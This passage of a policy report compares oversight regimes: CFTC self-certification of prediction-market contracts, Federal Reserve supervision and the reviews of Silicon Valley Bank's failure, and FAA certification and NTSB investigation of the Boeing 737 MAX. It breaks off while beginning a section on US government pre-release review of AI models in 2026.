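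Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and 131 in 2021, according to *CFTC Seeks Input on Gambling, Insider Trading Risks in Prediction Markets*. In January 2025 Kalshi used self-certification to start listing contracts on sports. The CFTC puts trading in 2025 at more than $25 billion. In November 2026 alone, volume reached $30.8 billion, according to an analyst quoted by Sieroty (2026) in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that applications to register as exchanges had more than doubled in a year.

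The CFTC reviewed each contract less closely as the number of contracts grew. In June 2026 it began to accept one set of documents for several closely related contracts, which its officials said would save time, according to Mondo Visione. The next month, however, its staff asked for more detail, complaining that exchanges were certifying broad templates that covered many possible contracts with different ways of determining the result. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts* explains that staff could not tell from a template whether each variation met the rules.

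Meanwhile, it was still unsettled whether sports contracts were legal. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Kalshi's contracts were sports bets and that Nevada could apply its gambling rules. By Kalshi's account, the judges relied heavily on a 2011 CFTC rule, which they read as a complete ban on contracts involving gaming. If they were right, Kalshi had certified that its contracts complied with rules that prohibited them. By November, three appeals courts had split two to one on the issue, and Utah had charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies a day after the CFTC sued to protect the company from the state's gambling laws (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

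The CFTC replaced the disputed rule on 4 December 2026. Sieroty reports that the new rule allows most sports contracts but excludes some, such as those on player injuries, referees' decisions and school sports. Surveillance will also improve. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

By the time the new rule appeared, the contracts had been trading for almost two years, and Kalshi's sports business alone was handling $11.7 billion a month. A regulator that wanted to ban the whole category would have to close a large industry with many satisfied customers and millions of dollars to spend on lawyers. An approval requirement would have forced the CFTC to answer the legal question before trading began. It might also have delayed useful contracts on inflation or the weather while the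 agency reviewed hundreds of contracts on football matches.

### An FDA for financial products

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed going back to approval in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). Under their plan, nobody could sell a new financial product until a government agency had approved it. The agency would ask whether people were likely to use the product mainly for insurance or for gambling.

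Posner and Weyl start from the fact that a trade can make both sides worse off overall even though each expects to gain. A farmer who sells wheat futures to a baker reduces the risk for both, since the farmer fears low prices and the baker fears high ones. Two speculators who disagree about the price of wheat take on a risk that neither had before, and one can win only what the other loses. Posner and Weyl borrowed their test from insurance law, which stops people from insuring a stranger's house because they would profit if it burned down.

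One objection to judging a contract by its purpose is that the same contract can be insurance for a farmer and a bet for a speculator. The farmer may need the speculator on a day when no baker wants to trade. Speculators' trades also reveal information. A CFTC advisory committee argued in 1976 that any actively traded contract was likely to benefit the economy through its prices, and that requiring proof of an economic purpose would discourage innovation. Posner and Weyl's test partly avoids the problem of mixed uses because it depends on a contract's main use, but an agency would still have to predict that use before anyone had traded.

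The comparison with medicines is weakest on prediction. No equivalent of a drug trial can show what a new mortgage security will do once banks own a trillion dollars of it, because the danger depends on how many banks hold it and how much they have borrowed. Without good tests, an agency could easily reject unfamiliar products and approve those with the best lobbyists. The proposal is more convincing for products whose use is easy to predict, such as contracts on the winner of a football match.

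### Reversible losses and the missing test

The FDA relaxed approval by reclassifying particular types of device, mostly after decades of use, and could look at their injury records first. Congress instead used a single law to exempt every later futures contract from approval, including kinds that nobody had yet invented. Rogers's results therefore support moving from strict to lighter review once a product is well understood, but they are not good evidence for skipping the strict stage.

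Neither relaxation tested what happens when the possible harm is large and irreversible. The devices that moved to Class I had caused few deaths before the move. A defective hip implant can disable someone permanently, but it injures only the person who has it, and a recall stops surgeons from implanting more. Most of the harm from a bad futures contract is financial, and a court can order compensation, though compensation does not cure a gambling addiction. Traders in event contracts must also deposit in advance the full amount they could lose, so one trader's bankruptcy does not leave the others unpaid.

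American finance has come closest to such a test with swaps, which are privately negotiated contracts to exchange payments. The 2000 law also exempted most swaps between large institutions from having to trade on an exchange. Swaps that insured mortgage debt then helped spread losses in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress moved much of the market onto exchanges and required firms to report their trades. But the crisis doesn't isolate the effect of dropping approval, because regulators also lacked basic information about who owed money to whom.

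## Bank supervision and the inspector general: Silicon Valley Bank

Banks face both approval and continuous supervision. An American bank needs a charter, a licence from a state or the federal government, before it can take deposits. Government examiners then inspect it for as long as it stays open. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed two days after announcing a loss. Its examiners had known about many of its weaknesses for years but had not made it fix them.

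### A licence, examiners and stress tests

A bank charter covers an institution rather than a product. SVB opened in California in 1983. It needed further permission to buy certain other companies, but not to take more deposits or invest them differently. Examiners are responsible for keeping up with such changes.

SVB's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Board in Washington sets policy and delegates most examinations to 12 regional Reserve Banks. The San Francisco Reserve Bank examined SVB, often alongside California's banking regulator. Examiners rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5 overall and on six components, including management and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand).

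GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains how examiners press a bank to change. They start with a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is serious. If the bank does not respond adequately, the regulator can obtain a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits to specific fixes. Formal orders and fines come next, and the bank usually stays open throughout.

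Stress tests add a check before harm occurs. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and uses the result to set how much capital the bank must have. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank with $10 billion of capital that would lose $6 billion in that recession would have $4 billion left, and might need more capital now.

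If a bank failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the inspector general of the bank's regulator to find out why and to review the regulator's supervision. The regulator cannot skip this "material loss review".

### Four years of warnings

SVB mostly served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Investment in that sector rose sharply during the pandemic, and SVB's customers deposited much of the money. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to $113 billion at the end of 2020 and $209 billion a year later. Customers with uninsured deposits have a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of SVB's deposits had no federal insurance, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office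 of Inspector General (OIG).

SVB put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were low. These bonds hardly ever default, but they lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about a fifth less once new bonds pay 4 percent. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. At the end of 2022, SVB had $15.2 billion of these losses and $15.5 billion of capital, so selling the bonds would have wiped out nearly all of that capital. Earlier that year, SVB had also removed its hedges, the contracts that would have protected it against rising rates.

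Supervisors noticed many of these problems but were slow to act on them:

| Date | What supervisors did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Warned that SVB's funding was concentrated and could be volatile | Gave it the top rating for liquidity |
| February 2021 | Issued three urgent findings on technology and planned an enforcement action | Dropped the action |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | All six were still open when SVB failed |
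| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit | All three were still open |
| June 2022 | Surveillance staff in Washington flagged SVB's bond losses | Examiners did not start a review of interest rate risk |
| August 2022 | Lowered the overall rating from 2 to 3 and planned a memorandum of understanding | SVB failed before they delivered it |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on SVB's interest rate models and planned another downgrade | SVB failed before the downgrade took effect |

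SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review. More than a dozen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest rates. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in SVB's handling of interest rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but raised them only as informal advice.

The examiners' time was also poorly matched to the bank's risks. The Federal Reserve planned SVB's examinations with a model designed for much smaller banks. For 2019, the model recommended 3,920 hours on loans and 50 on liquidity. Examiners spent more time than the model recommended, but their total hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, the year the bank passed $100 billion in assets.

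In 2021 a team that specialised in large banks began to take over, and by 2022 supervision hours had risen to 24,719. The new team soon found serious weaknesses and proposed a lower liquidity rating. Because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only four months earlier, officials postponed the new ratings by six months to gather more evidence.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting, although no formal policy required it. This is where supervision differs most clearly from approval, because SVB kept growing while its examiners gathered evidence, whereas a drugmaker must gather evidence before it can sell a drug.

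### The stress test SVB never took

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which stricter standards automatically applied to banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve did so, but weakened the standards for banks of SVB's size. SVB's average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion in June 2021. Because the rules allowed time to prepare, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

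An earlier stress test would probably have missed the main danger to SVB, which was rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with short-term rates near zero, and falling rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

The old liquidity rule would have been more useful. It required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's reviewers calculated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. SVB would have had to respond to the shortfall, though the reviewers noted that it might have chosen to stay small enough to avoid the full rule.

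### Two days in March

| Day in March 2023 | Events | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise about $2 billion | No figure |
| Thursday 9 | Customers rush to move their money | $42 billion |
| Friday 10 | California closes the bank | Requests for another $100 billion |

Together, the withdrawals and requests came to about 85 percent of SVB's deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. SVB lost deposits about 35 times as fast on Thursday. Many of its customers knew one another or had the same investors, and warnings spread quickly on social media.

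Supervisors had been working on the memorandum of understanding for more than seven months. The draft that the Federal Reserve's reviewers cite is dated 10 March 2023, the day SVB closed. Examiners had scheduled their review of the bank's interest rate risk for May.

The run happened too fast for any examination to keep pace. Supervisors needed to act in the 16 months after the liquidity findings, or at least in the nine months after the surveillance warning. As with Vioxx, most of the delay came after people inside the system had spotted the danger.

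On 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature Bank, which had failed that weekend, so depositors could get their money back. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, first estimated its loss on SVB at $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion. By law, it must recover the cost of protecting uninsured deposits through a special charge on banks. The government could undo most of the direct harm to depositors because the harm was financial and the government was willing to pay.

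### Three reports on the same failure

| Reviewer | Time taken | Access | Main criticism of supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | Under seven weeks | Full supervisory records, internal messages and staff interviews | Missed the scale of the problem and acted too slowly, partly because of weaker rules |
| GAO | Under six weeks | Examination records and staff interviews, but no detailed working papers | Did not escalate in time |
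| Inspector general | About six months | Examination records, working papers and 25 interviews | Treated a large bank like a small one, handed it over badly and neglected interest rates |

All three blamed SVB's managers first, although they interviewed officials rather than the bank's executives. They also agreed that supervisors should have acted sooner but gave different weight to the reasons.

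The Federal Reserve's reviewers listed the looser rules of 2018 and 2019, and the softer attitude that came with them, among four main causes of the bank's failure. The ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) notes that they also conceded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the central bank blamed the 2018 law instead of inflation and its own interest rate rises. Higher rates did cause the bond losses, but other banks faced the same rates without failing.

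The inspector general treated the looser rules as one reason for thin examinations but focused on how the examiners worked. GAO gave more weight to the lack of automatic triggers. Since 2011 it had urged regulators to consider requiring early action when a bank shows warning signs other than falling capital. Such a trigger might have reduced the need for officials to agree before acting.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had enough power but focused too much on management processes. The inspector general's findings partly support this. The large-bank team concentrated on procedures and neglected SVB's deteriorating finances. But the earlier team had made the opposite mistake by continuing to rate the bank well for its strong financial results despite its weak risk management.

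The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of SVB more frankly than a critic might expect. The staff who wrote the review had not supervised SVB directly, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023). Its chapter on supervision revealed that Board staff had rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The Board also published confidential examination records. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* explains that, without such records, outsiders can hardly judge whether supervisors made a mistake.

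### What happened to the recommendations

The inspector general made seven recommendations, asking the Board to fit examinations to a bank's size and business, prepare earlier when a bank is about to become large, and pay closer attention to financial risks. The Board accepted all seven and promised to carry them out by the end of 2024.

Since then, attention to financial risk has had the most support. In late 2025 the Board told examiners to focus on serious financial dangers instead of procedures and paperwork. It had also begun to broaden its stress tests. In 2024 it examined how large banks would cope with a sudden rise in the cost of deposits, but the results did not affect how much capital the banks had to hold.

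Policy on staffing and ratings moved in the opposite direction. The inspector general had found that SVB received too few examiner hours, but in October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent. The next month, the Board changed its ratings so that a large banking company could have one deficient rating and still count as "well managed". SVB's parent company had exactly one deficient rating in August 2022, though the bank's own overall rating of 3 would still have counted against it.

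In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules that would make all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count the unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital, but they had not finalised the proposal by the end of 2025. When SVB failed, regulators had still not adopted the early-warning triggers that GAO first suggested 12 years earlier. In a later report described by Banking Dive, GAO recommended further changes, including a central system at the FDIC for tracking supervisory recommendations.

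In 2026 the Federal Reserve commissioned another review, from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by calling the 2023 one internal, rushed and limited in scope. Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that Starling found deep cultural failures in supervision. In October Bowman said that supervisors had known of major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*. In 2023 the inspector general had already described the June 2022 warning.

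The new review's independence is also open to doubt. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules that the Federal Reserve's reviewers blamed. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed those rules. Stephen Scott, the investigator hired for the review, promised to focus on "facts, not politics", but some observers were doubtful (Campbell, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, 2026).

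The 2023 review had a similar weakness, since Michael Barr, who commissioned it, favoured stricter rules. Each vice chair ordered a review that supported their own plans for supervision. Bowman has used Starling's findings to justify new reporting practices and a restructuring. A material loss review is less vulnerable to this because the law specifies when it happens and what it must cover.

### Madoff and the power to investigate

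An inspector general can also investigate officials' conduct in much more depth than the SVB reviewers did. The best example comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US investment markets. For years, Bernard Madoff ran a fraud that paid existing investors with money from new ones. After it collapsed in December 2008, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general, H. David Kotz, to find out why staff had missed it.

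Kotz published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* in August 2009. The SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff never independently verified that Madoff was making the trades he reported. In 2006 he gave SEC lawyers the number of his account at the clearing house that holds most American shares. Nobody checked the account, although doing so would have exposed the fraud.

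Kotz's office collected millions of emails, took testimony under oath and interviewed Madoff in jail. It also investigated whether an SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece had influenced an examination, and concluded that it had not. An agency's own staff can examine what its procedures missed, but they may be reluctant to question colleagues about personal conduct and usually lack the legal power to compel evidence from outsiders.

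The inspector general used little of this power in the material loss review of SVB. The review states that it served no investigatory purpose, and all 25 people interviewed for it were current or former Federal Reserve staff. It also reports that SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Reserve Bank that supervised SVB. The inspector general found no sign that this influenced supervision, but said it created the appearance of a conflict of interest. Officials had considered removing him from the board after SVB's ratings fell, but kept him partly because his departure might have alerted the market.

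### What an inspector general cannot do

An inspector general reviews a bank failure only after the money has been lost. The review is a poor substitute for an inquiry into the bank, and it can only recommend changes. After its inspector general reported on the Madoff fraud, the SEC disciplined eight employees and fired none.

Recommendations may not change much even when the agency agrees with them. According to the Federal Reserve's review of SVB, the inspector general studied 35 bank failures in 2011 and found that many examiners had spotted serious risks but had not acted on them in time. Twelve years later, reviewers made almost the same criticism of SVB's supervisors.

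Inspectors general also depend on people who can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again. One of the eight had led the office that counted the unfinished drug trials under accelerated approval. The requirement to give notice and reasons can therefore delay a removal and make it more embarrassing, but it does not make an inspector general's job secure.

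The chair of the Federal Reserve appoints its inspector general, which makes the office less exposed to the president but lets the head of the agency choose its auditor. Kupiec (2023) suggested in Senate testimony that an inspector general confirmed by the Senate might improve accountability. That would make the office more independent of the Federal Reserve, but probably less independent of the White House.

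## Aircraft certification and crash investigation: the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation separates approval from investigation more sharply than banking does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft designs, licenses airlines and pilots, and can ground a type of aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but can't write rules or start enforcement cases, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The board is small, with 416 employees in September 2025 and a budget of about $145 million a year.

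### Investigation without blame

A mechanic who expects a lawsuit or a prosecution has good reason to say little to an investigator. International rules therefore make prevention the only purpose of an air accident investigation. American law adds some protection by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, and by letting the board publish transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the recordings themselves. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to build their own cases.

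Investigators also have unusually good evidence. Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. When an American-built aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it crashed usually leads the inquiry and the NTSB takes part. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate that after a crash in Indonesia, NTSB staff helped to download the recorders, dismantle a suspect sensor, run simulations and interview maintenance workers. Advisers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker went with them to the crash site, so Boeing was supplying expertise to an investigation of its own design.

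Crashes are rare, so investigators also need to hear about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood how low they could fly, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

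Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the safety information. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Like voluntary reports about medicines, these reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs.

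### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show through tests and analysis that a new design meets the FAA's safety standards. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to judge compliance on its behalf. Boeing pays these "authorized representatives", who are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that by 2015 the FAA had found some representatives acting in Boeing's interests. Boeing paid $12 million to settle that and other matters.

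The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the MAX as the 12th variation on that design, reviewing mainly what had changed. A small addition can affect the whole product, so this approach has the same weakness as clearing a medical device because it resembles an older one. The approach also suited airlines, which wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

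The MAX had larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilot corrected this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

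Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. A higher classification would have required more protection against failure. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding at once. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not reproduce the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

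In March 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power to turn the nose down. Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and kept the "major" classification. But it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed, or send the FAA documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's test pilots knew about the new version, but key certification engineers did not.

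About three hours after Boeing managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. But Boeing employees had been playing down MCAS since 2013. Presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative approved the plan.

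Republicans on the committee called its report partisan, but the DOT Office of Inspector General also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's authorized representatives were not independent enough. The office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had still followed the established certification process. That process relied on the manufacturer to identify the important changes, and The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not called it significant. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but its approval of MCAS came close to letting Boeing assess itself.

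### The 132 days between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Afterwards the captain reported several warning messages but did not mention the stabiliser or switching off its motor. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

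Flight data soon pointed to MCAS. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted stabiliser movement. The directive did not name MCAS, and many pilots did not know the software existed.

On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives the period the estimate covers as 30 years, while Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives it as 45.

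The same estimate implied a fairly small short-term risk. At full size, the fleet would fly 144,000 aircraft-years over 30 years, or about 9,600 for each crash. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If about 350 aircraft flew until then, they would add roughly 200 aircraft-years, with about a 2 percent chance of another crash. The real figure would be somewhat higher because the fleet would take years to reach full size.

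The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption that 99 pilots out of 100 would respond correctly. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault by then. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Two flights are too few to establish how often pilots would fail, but they made a failure rate of 1 percent hard to believe.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the meantime. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash when it made the estimate. But in a written answer, he said the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The agency also argued that its directive was a sufficient precaution.

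On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The crew had apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive advised, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The motor then seems to have come back on, and MCAS activated again.

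Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the MAX after this second crash because it closely resembled the first. Officials at first declined, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after every other aviation authority had done so.

Investigators suspected MCAS within days of the first crash, much sooner than the risks of Vioxx were detected, but as with Vioxx, most of the delay came after the warning. The formal inquiries came too late to help prevent the second crash. The NTSB made its seven recommendations on the MAX in September 2019, and Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash a month later.

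### Grounding and reform

The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA itself judged whether the changes met its standards instead of delegating the decision to Boeing's employees. It cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The Justice Department handled the question of blame separately, and Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

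In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical systems. It also now approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine managers who pressure them.

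The FAA has become quicker to ground aircraft. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Eight people had minor injuries, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft within hours. It is less clear that the agency has become better at finding problems before they cause harm. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits among the causes. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General still judged the FAA's methods for finding and fixing Boeing production problems ineffective, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*.

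### When the regulator says no

The Secretary of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed since 1967. This is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the figure excludes open recommendations and counts a minor change to a manual the same as new equipment for every airliner. The rate was lower for the aviation recommendations that the board closed in 2025, with 17 acceptable responses and eight unacceptable ones.

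The deadliest American air disaster since 2001 is a harder test of oversight. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These data existed before the collision, but the FAA had not used them to reroute the helicopters.

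In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters away from aircraft using one of the runways, and the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The full investigation ended in January 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards, and for failing to review its data or act on earlier recommendations.

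In September the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The NTSB uses that label when the FAA disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or delays, so some of the 11 responses may still improve. The most important dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

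FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. In December 2025, the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to require the equipment, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The House passed its own bill 396 to 10 in April 2026, and by mid-September neither bill had become law.

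The FAA is not always wrong to refuse a recommendation from the board, because it has to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, while the board can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety. The refusal on ADS-B In is harder to defend, because the board had been recommending the equipment for years and both chambers of Congress had voted to act.

### How much safer, and why

Flying has become much safer over the past half-century. In a 2024 study in the *Journal of Air Transport Management*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the risk of death per airline boarding worldwide fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

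Crash investigation is part of the reason flying became safer. In 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem and not responding to the crew's concerns about fuel. The board recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and airlines around the world adopted the idea. More reliable engines, better weather forecasts, simulators and stricter certification also made flying safer, and nobody can neatly separate their effects from those of investigation. Many improvements needed an investigator to identify a hazard, an engineer to design a remedy and a regulator to require it.

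Private flying is a rough comparison. The same board investigates crashes of small private aircraft, but their fatal accident rate has only about halved since the early 1980s, from around two per 100,000 flight hours to one. Private pilots often fly alone, with less training and simpler equipment, and many of their aircraft have no recorders. Investigation seems to help much more when investigators have good data and a regulator can require a whole industry to apply the lessons.

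Commercial aviation meets those conditions. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in a limited number of aircraft types. A fault in one aircraft therefore probably exists in hundreds of others, and one remedy can protect them all. Flight recorders usually survive a crash and let investigators reconstruct the last minutes of the flight. A regulator can then ground the whole type while airlines carry most of their passengers in other aircraft.

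The losses are also bounded, because a crash can kill hundreds of people but leaves the rest of the fleet intact, and the authorities have time to prevent the next one. Learning from the first accident is a much worse strategy where that accident could be catastrophic for a whole society, which is a problem for proposals to copy the safety board for AI. Even in aviation, the strategy depends on officials using the time they have. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA waited four and a half months to ground the aircraft, although it had the same power to do so as it had after the Alaska Airlines blowout.

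## The United States reviews AI models before release, 2026

Congress has given no agency a power over AI models comparable to the FAA's clear legal power to refuse a new aircraft or ground an old one. But in the summer of 2026 two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, held models back from the public until federal officials were satisfied. The government described its review as voluntary, and formally it was, but in practice it came to work much like approval, because officials had shown that they could force a model off the market and every developer would soon have another one for them to review.

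### From testing agreements to Mythos

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026, other leading developers agreed to do the same. The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for informing the public about the tests. Officials could warn a company about a danger, but the company decided whether to release the model.

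In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair their systems or attackers break into them, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public but gave it to selected organisations for defensive work.

By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This was a reversal for President Trump, who had revoked President Biden's AI order within hours of returning to office. O'Brien (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled.

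### Executive Order 14409

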